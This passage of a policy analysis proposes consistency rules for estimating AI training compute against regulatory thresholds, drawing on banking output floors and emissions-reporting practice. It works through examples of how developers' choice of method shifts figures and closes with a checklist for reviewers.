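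A floor is also vulnerable to political pressure, because every bank it constrains has a reason to want it lower. European banks have called for a weaker one. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) argues for keeping it because the committee's studies documented the problem it addresses. The European Commission promises to assess the floor's impact in its *Questions and answers on the Report* on banking competitiveness. Of the possible changes, making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

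US regulators have instead proposed removing much of the choice. Their March 2026 plan would require the largest banks to do one set of capital calculations rather than two (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes standard methods for credit risk and operational risk, such as losses from fraud or system failures. Banks could still use models for market risk, and the plan rejects the output floor there, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Credit risk would not need a floor because banks couldn't use their own models for it. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, reports that the US position leaves the EU with difficult decisions, since a rule meant to make banks comparable across borders is less useful when a large jurisdiction drops it.

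### Reporting two figures for the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is the most widely used standard for corporate emissions. Since 2015, its guidance has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity using two methods if they operate in any market with suitable electricity contracts or certificates. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for, and can include renewable energy certificates bought separately from the power.

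Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. Suppose it also buys wind certificates for 90,000 MWh. The remaining 10,000 MWh count at 0.5 tonnes each, because other customers have already claimed much of the clean supply, so its market-based figure is 5,000 tonnes. Readers see both figures and can ask why they differ.

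A company that reports both figures can still rely on the more favorable one, because it may use either to track its climate target as long as it says which. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied companies with such targets from 2015 to 2019. Once they removed the reductions claimed through certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased energy were no longer falling fast enough for the 1.5°C goal. Having the second figure made this problem easier to find.

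The Protocol also requires a company that tracks its emissions against a base year to recalculate that year's figure if a change of method or better data would change it significantly. Suppose a company reported 50,000 tonnes for its base year, and a more accurate method would have given 44,000. If it reports 42,000 tonnes this year by the new method, the apparent cut is 16% without recalculation and about 5% with it.

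This is stricter than IAS 8, which would probably treat the more accurate method as a change of estimate and leave the old figure unchanged. The word "significant" weakens the requirement, because the company chooses its own threshold for recalculation, although it has to disclose that threshold and is supposed to apply it consistently.

After a decade of dual reporting, the Protocol is revising its rules on purchased electricity. A draft opened for consultation in October 2025 keeps both figures but tightens the rules for the market-based one. Certificates would have to come from power generated in the same hour that the company used electricity, and in a place that could plausibly have supplied it. If only 50,000 of the 90,000 MWh in the example passed those tests, the market-based figure would rise from 5,000 to 25,000 tonnes. The Protocol planned to publish the final version in 2027.

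### Where training compute differs

Restatement works best for a quantity that a company reports every year. A developer trains a model once, and its next model may have a different design, run on different chips and legitimately need a different estimation method. Recalculating the older model's figure with the new method would show the effect of the change, but only if the developer had kept the logs from the older training run.

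Requiring two reports to agree limits a company's choice of method only if readers of the second report want the opposite of what the company would prefer to say in the first. Company accounts have such readers, because shareholders want high profits. Few training compute figures are public, and it isn't clear that investors would punish a developer for a low one.

The banking and accounting rules also rely on people whose job is to check the figures. Auditors examine company accounts, and supervisors approve a bank's models before the bank uses them. Training compute has no comparable profession with agreed procedures and experience of what normal records look like. The yearly audits in Illinois may help to create one, at least for the largest developers.

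If a company's profit is 3% too low, its tax bill is usually about 3% too low, and a bank with slightly low risk weights holds slightly less capital. But near a compute threshold, a small difference can decide whether a duty applies at all, so an accountant's usual tolerance for immaterial differences would be too generous there.

A regulator would lose less by prescribing a single method for training compute than for banks' models, which makes training compute easier to regulate. The Basel Committee wanted to keep some variety among banks' models, because identical models could make the financial system less stable. Variety in how developers count operations has no such benefit.

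## Writing consistency rules for training compute

A regulator can limit developers' choice of estimation method without prescribing a single one. A good rule removes an option that developers can exploit, leaves the highest and lowest permitted figures close together, takes little work to follow, and is hard to get around. Few of the rules proposed so far meet all four criteria, and several work only in combination with others.

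### Reporting both estimates

Erben and colleagues propose comparing the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold, which would stop developers from picking whichever method gives the lower figure. This would take little extra work, because a company that spends millions on a training run already tracks its chips, parameters and tokens.

The weakness is in the averaging. Suppose the two estimates are 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their geometric mean is

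√(6 × 10^24 × 1.5 × 10^25) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

which is below the EU threshold, although the second estimate exceeds it by half. The harmonic mean in the study's annex gives 8.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues want a large gap between the estimates to prompt a closer look, but the only limit they give is a factor of ten, beyond which they would treat the gap as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates of 3.1 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 are within that limit, and their mean is 9.8 × 10^24.

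If only one of two estimates is correct, averaging them replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. The argument for averaging is that it reduces the disagreement from a factor of 1.4, the average in the comparison of 23 models, to about 1.18. But any two numbers that differ by a factor of 1.4 are within a factor of about 1.18 of their geometric mean, so the reduction doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth.

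Averaging can also let a developer get under the threshold by assuming a lower utilisation. Suppose its architecture-based count is a well-supported 1.2 × 10^25, and the hardware-based estimate agrees at a measured utilisation of 40%. If the developer instead assumes 27%, which is well within the range that Erben and colleagues call typical, the hardware-based estimate falls to 8.1 × 10^24 and the geometric mean of the two falls to 9.9 × 10^24.

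If the higher of the two estimates is compared with the threshold, a developer can't get below the threshold by lowering only one of them. However, the hardware-based estimate often includes work that need not count. For example, if the chips repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, a model trained with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP would be reported at 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should be able to subtract such work before the comparison, provided it lists what it subtracted.

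A regulator could also require an explanation when the estimates differ by more than a set factor. The table applies the three rules to the EU threshold of 10^25, using a factor of 1.5.

| Estimates (FLOP) | Cause of the gap | Geometric mean | Higher estimate | Explanation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 | Unknown | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 | Work that 6ND leaves out | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | No |
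| 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 | Recomputation only | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | No |

A rule that requires an explanation only when the two estimates differ by a fixed factor misses smaller gaps that decide whether a model crosses a threshold. It would be better to require an explanation whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, however close they are. All three developers in the table would then have to explain their gaps, and the one whose gap came only from recomputation could still report 8.0 × 10^24. This would mean a few pages of extra work for perhaps a few dozen models. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the explanations. A developer could also avoid the requirement by deriving both estimates from the same inputs, so a second rule about utilisation is needed.

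### Leaving small items untracked

Erben and colleagues' 20% rule would let developers certify the combined share of their untracked items without submitting a figure for each. The 20% comes from rounding up the 18% measurement error that remained after averaging. But measurement errors can raise or lower the reported figure, while leaving items out can only lower it.

In the last invented example, generating 10 trillion tokens with the teacher took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 19% of the 1.06 × 10^25 total. Leaving that compute untracked lowers the reported figure to 8.6 × 10^24. If a regulator allowed developers to leave 20% untracked in addition to the EU's 30% error margin, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could appear just below the 10^25 threshold.

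A safer rule would excuse developers from tracking small items but still count them. A developer that didn't measure them would assume that they make up the full 20% and divide its tracked total by 0.8. A tracked total of 7 × 10^24 would become 8.8 × 10^24, still under the threshold. A tracked total of 8.5 × 10^24 would become 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so the developer would have a good reason to measure the small items properly. Most developers would save as much effort as under the original proposal, and those close to the threshold would gain nothing by leaving small items unmeasured.

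### A default formula with fixed definitions

Another option is to set a default formula that developers can depart from only with a reason. Erben and colleagues come close to this. They prefer 6ND, and ideally they would have developers write down a formula for each training phase and link it to their records.

The choice of default matters a great deal. For the invented 100-billion-parameter model with its long reinforcement learning stage, 6ND gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for all the tokens it trained on. Adding attention and the generation of every answer gives 1.21 × 10^25. If plain 6ND were the default, the developer could report the lower figure without justifying anything. A fuller default would be

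training compute = (6N + 6 × L × d × S) × D + (2N + 2 × L × d × S) × G

where D is the number of tokens the model trained on and G the number it generated for training. N counts active parameters, and L, d and S are the layers, width and average sequence length, as before. The developer would apply the formula to each stage separately. If another model generated the data, that model's parameters, layers and width would go into the second half.

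The formula still leaves room for different ways of counting N and D. For OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, the choice of which vocabulary tables to include changes the active parameter count by up to 25%. Two definitions would remove most of that freedom:

- D counts a token every time the model processes it in a step that led to the final weights. It includes prompts and leaves out padding.
- N counts the parameters that the chips multiply by a token's values in the forward pass. It includes the output layer, shared experts and routers, but not tables in which the software only looks up a row.

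Developers already have these numbers, so applying the definitions would take almost no extra work. The definitions would have to be extended for unusual designs. Erben and colleagues point out that some image models use the same parameters many times on different parts of an image, in which case N should include a parameter once for each use.

Developers would need to justify only the departures from the default formula that lower the figure. The regulator could also limit the size of these departures, much as the output floor does for banks. The banks' floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, which would let a model at about 1.38 × 10^25 by the default formula be reported as below 10^25, so the limit for training compute would have to be much tighter. A 95% floor would allow this only for models up to about 1.05 × 10^25.

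### Measuring utilisation on the chips

If a rule required developers to measure utilisation on the chips, they could no longer assume a convenient value or calculate it from 6ND. The remaining disagreement might be similar to that in Nvidia's comparison, where chip readings differed from the software's own figures by 2 to 12% on average for large jobs.

The rule should ask for the FLOP/s that each chip achieved, over the same hours as the chip count, and for the share of operations in each number format. Otherwise, a developer could average over a favourable period or convert counter readings to FLOP/s with the wrong peak speed. Reporting these figures would take little effort, since averages for each stage would be enough. Developers whose chips lack suitable counters could instead profile a sample of steps from every stage.

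### Adding the error margin before comparing

The European Commission (2025) expects providers to document the uncertainty in their estimates, but the documented uncertainty has no effect on whether a model crosses the threshold. A stricter rule would add the provider's error margin to its estimate before comparing it with the threshold.

| Error margin the developer can support | Highest estimate that stays below 10^25 |
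|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^24 |

A developer with poor records would have to stay further below the threshold than one with good records, which rightly encourages good record-keeping. As long as developers state their margins honestly, no model above the threshold could appear below it. A developer could get around the rule by claiming a 5% margin without evidence, so the regulator should assume 30% unless the developer shows that its estimate is better. EngGPT2, whose developers calculated its compute for the EU rules, would pass this test at the lower threshold of 10^23.

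A 30% margin would burden some developers whose models really are below the threshold, since a model at 8 × 10^24 would count as above it. The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, so the Commission probably couldn't use guidelines to impose the full duties on such a model. It could more plausibly ask the developer to describe its method, which would close the gap in the present rules for models reported just under the threshold.

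### Using the same method every time

A rule modelled on accounting would require a developer to use the same method for all its models, and to restate earlier figures if it changed methods.

Suppose a developer used the hardware-based method to report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for its last model, and uses 6ND to report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the next one. Applying 6ND to the older model gives 1.1 × 10^25, about 15% lower. If switching methods had the same effect on the new model, the hardware-based method would have given about 1.06 × 10^25. The reviewer can then ask for the actual hardware-based figure.

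A consistency rule stops a developer from switching methods for only the one model near a threshold, but a developer that has always used 6ND can keep using it, and a new developer can still choose from the same range of figures. To limit the work involved, a developer that changes methods could restate figures for only its previous model and any others within a factor of two of a threshold. Developers could still argue, sometimes correctly, that a new design needs a new method. They could also train the model through a new subsidiary with no history, so the rule should apply to the whole corporate group, as the US rule on LIFO inventory accounting now does.

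The Frontier Model Forum holds that the estimation method should depend on the context. Casper and colleagues criticise this flexibility as a loophole. Developers could narrow the disagreement by keeping every estimate they make, because a rough first estimate does no harm when the reviewer can see it next to the final one.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. That is sensible for safety tests, which are expensive to repeat. For training compute, it would hide useful comparisons, and the variant a developer considers best may not be the one that took the most compute. Listing the extra compute for each variant would take one line.

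The same rule could cover reports to different audiences. A developer's EU and California figures may differ because the laws count different things, but the developer should be able to list the items that explain the difference. Energy reports provide another check, because a model's energy and compute figures should be based on the same number of chip-hours.

### Matching the two sides of the one-third test

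A company that modifies another developer's model in the EU should use the same method to estimate the original model's training compute and the modification's compute when comparing them. Suppose the original took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and both companies repeated the whole forward pass to save memory.

| Where the company includes recomputation | Original (FLOP) | One-third limit | Modification (FLOP) | Over the limit? |
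|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Both figures | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Only the original | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |

Any convention that changes both figures by the same percentage cancels out, so this rule works even if the regulator hasn't decided which convention is right. The rule doesn't remove an error in only one of the figures, such as a wrong token count for the original.

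The main difficulty is that the company may not have the original developer's inputs. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the draft code of practice at the time had providers disclose training compute to authorities, but not to the companies that build on their models. The AI Office could calculate the ratio and tell the company only whether the ratio exceeds one-third. The company would not need to estimate the original model's compute, and the original developer's figure would stay confidential.

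### Itemised reports, a cost threshold and regular revision

Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. Developers would justify each estimate and each exemption, whether for a technical reason, an open resource or safety work. The report doesn't forbid any choice, so by itself it wouldn't narrow the range of possible figures. But a developer that left out 4 × 10^24 FLOP for synthetic data would have to record the omission and explain it. If an entry were false, regulators could punish the developer for false reporting, which is easier than punishing it for choosing a favourable method.

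Consistency rules would allow reasonable estimates where exact information is unavailable, for example when a developer buys answers from another company's closed model. Regulators or standards bodies could publish templates, accepted estimation methods and tolerable error margins. Without a template, each company would group its items differently, and reviewers would struggle to compare reports.

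Casper and colleagues also propose a cost threshold that would trigger duties on its own. Synthetic data takes a lot of compute but costs less than data written by people, which takes none. A developer can therefore lower its compute or its cost by raising the other, but keeping both low is harder. Developers can also get a firm cost figure for purchased services from invoices, even when they don't know how much compute those services used.

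The effect of adding a cost threshold depends on how the law combines it with the compute threshold. If a model has to exceed both, as under California's vetoed SB 1047, a developer can avoid the rule by reporting a figure below either one. The cost figure also depends on how it is calculated. The hypothetical run cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, but a company that owns its chips might claim that an hour costs it only $1. The law would have to set the price per chip-hour or specify how to calculate it.

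Their last proposal is to revise thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The European Commission promises to review its guidelines when practical experience or new technology makes it necessary, but sets no timetable. Frequent revision removes loopholes sooner but can change the rules in the middle of a developer's training run. Erben and colleagues describe a developer that plans to use a technique the definition excludes, but the regulator includes it before release. Applying the definition in force when the main run started would avoid this. Some developers might start early to keep the old definition, but training usually takes two to six months, so the advantage wouldn't last long.

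### Objections from developers

Developers have good reasons to keep their inputs secret. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* warns that even total compute could be "highly sensitive information". A competitor that knows a model's token count and size learns how its developer balanced the two, whereas chip-hours and achieved speed reveal only the total if the model is closed. Keeping an open model's token count secret has little value once the total is public, because anyone can divide the total by six times the parameter count to get a rough token count.

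Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold the inputs from the public than from a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the AI Act's confidentiality duties cover the documentation that providers hand over, including trade secrets. Developers could publish the total, the method and the list of exclusions, and give the token counts and chip-hours only to the regulator. Outside researchers could then check whether two companies used the same rules, but not whether the inputs were right.

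The burden on small firms depends on the compute level at which the detailed rules begin. A firm could first estimate its compute with 6ND plus a rough addition for generated data, and stop there if the result is below half the threshold. Above that, it would need a second estimate and measured utilisation. Few small firms train models of that size, but some modify them, and those firms would benefit most from having the AI Office calculate the ratio.

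New techniques are a more serious problem for a fixed formula. Erben and colleagues expect new techniques to appear in less than a year, and warn that any definition encourages designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. A developer whose model doesn't fit the default formula could instead start from the measured total for its chips and subtract what the law excludes.

Before training ends, some inputs to a compute estimate are only planned values. Suppose a developer expects to run 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 25 to 35 days at 35 to 45% utilisation. The hardware-based estimate then ranges from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP. The architecture-based estimate is usually narrower at this stage, because the developer has already chosen the sizes of the model and dataset.

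Erben and colleagues suggest that developers send a first notification when they commit their chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. One passage of their paper puts the first notification three to four weeks before training, and another puts it no more than two weeks before. The first notification should give a range, and the later ones should use the same method with measured values in place of planned ones. If the developer also changes the method, it should show the effect of that change separately from the effect of the measured values. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the figure fell because the run was shorter or because the method changed.

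### Standards and regulators' plans

No international standard for counting training compute appears to exist yet. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* recommends that the AI Office support work on one and accept robust estimates in the meantime. In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a document on training efficiency. Its abstract describes factors that affect efficiency and ways to improve it (ISO, 2026). These could help developers compare training strategies, but the abstract doesn't specify which operations to count.

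In the EU, a delegated act on measurement methods would apply to the technical documentation, so it wouldn't directly change how providers assess the 10^25 threshold. But providers that reported a lower total for the threshold than in their documentation would have to explain the difference, so the act could in practice limit their choice of method for the threshold too.

Work on measuring AI's energy use may produce usable rules sooner. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study for the Commission that will contribute to a measurement framework. The Commission says measuring energy use requires data on computational resources and hardware. If the framework specifies how to record which chips were used and for how long, regulators could use the same records to check training compute.

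South Korea's rules are more detailed. The country's AI Basic Act places safety duties on AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP if they also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. According to the law firm BKL, guidelines for the act explain when to assess total training compute, what to include and how to calculate it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists three approaches from the guidelines: theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs. A developer in South Korea may therefore have at least as much choice of method as one in the EU.

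The draft notice that accompanies the guidelines counts all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets developers leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in performance. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected in August that the notice doesn't define a substantial contribution. The objection is justified, because a developer could argue that answers it discarded during reinforcement learning contributed nothing, and a regulator could reply that the developer needed them to find the good ones.

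The Business Software Alliance wants the ministry to postpone the notice until a study group set up in March 2026 has finished reviewing the law. It expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still appropriate. Waiting would spare companies from preparing for rules that may soon change, but defining the term now would help for as long as the threshold exists.

### What still needs a policy decision

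Rules on method, tokens and utilisation can bring two good-faith estimates of the same operations close together, but they can't determine which operations to count in a model's total. Llama 4 Maverick's figure is about 24 times larger when it includes the training of its teacher model. Both figures would comply with every rule above, and better measurement would not remove the difference.

Whether a teacher model's training compute should count towards its student's total depends on what the threshold is for. Excluding it favours companies that already own a very large model, because they can train strong students that stay below the threshold. Including it could place the heaviest duties on a small model that learned only a little from its teacher. A legislator or regulator has to choose between these effects as a matter of policy.

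The same is true of synthetic data, work done only for safety, and full-sized models that the developer trained but didn't release. Erben and colleagues add that a rule on synthetic data should treat companies that generate it the same as those that buy it. That principle is reasonable, but a regulator could satisfy it by counting the data for both or for neither. Once the regulator has decided what to count, a consistency rule can require all developers to follow that decision and list what they left out.

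### What a reviewer should request

- The reported total, the law and definition it follows, the method, and the error margin with the evidence for it.
- Every earlier estimate for the same model, including the one from before training, with the reason for each change.
- A hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, with an explanation if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold.
- For each stage, the tokens trained on, the tokens generated and the average sequence length.
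- The active parameter count, and which vocabulary tables, experts and extra heads it includes.
- For each stage, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the measured FLOP/s per chip and the number formats.
- A list of everything the developer subtracted or left out, with the amount and the reason.
- The source of the starting weights and the compute behind them.
- The size of any teacher or data-generating model, the tokens it produced, and whether and when the data became public.
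- The method used for the developer's previous model and for other regulators, with restated figures if it changed.
- For a modified model, the calculations for both sides of the one-third test.
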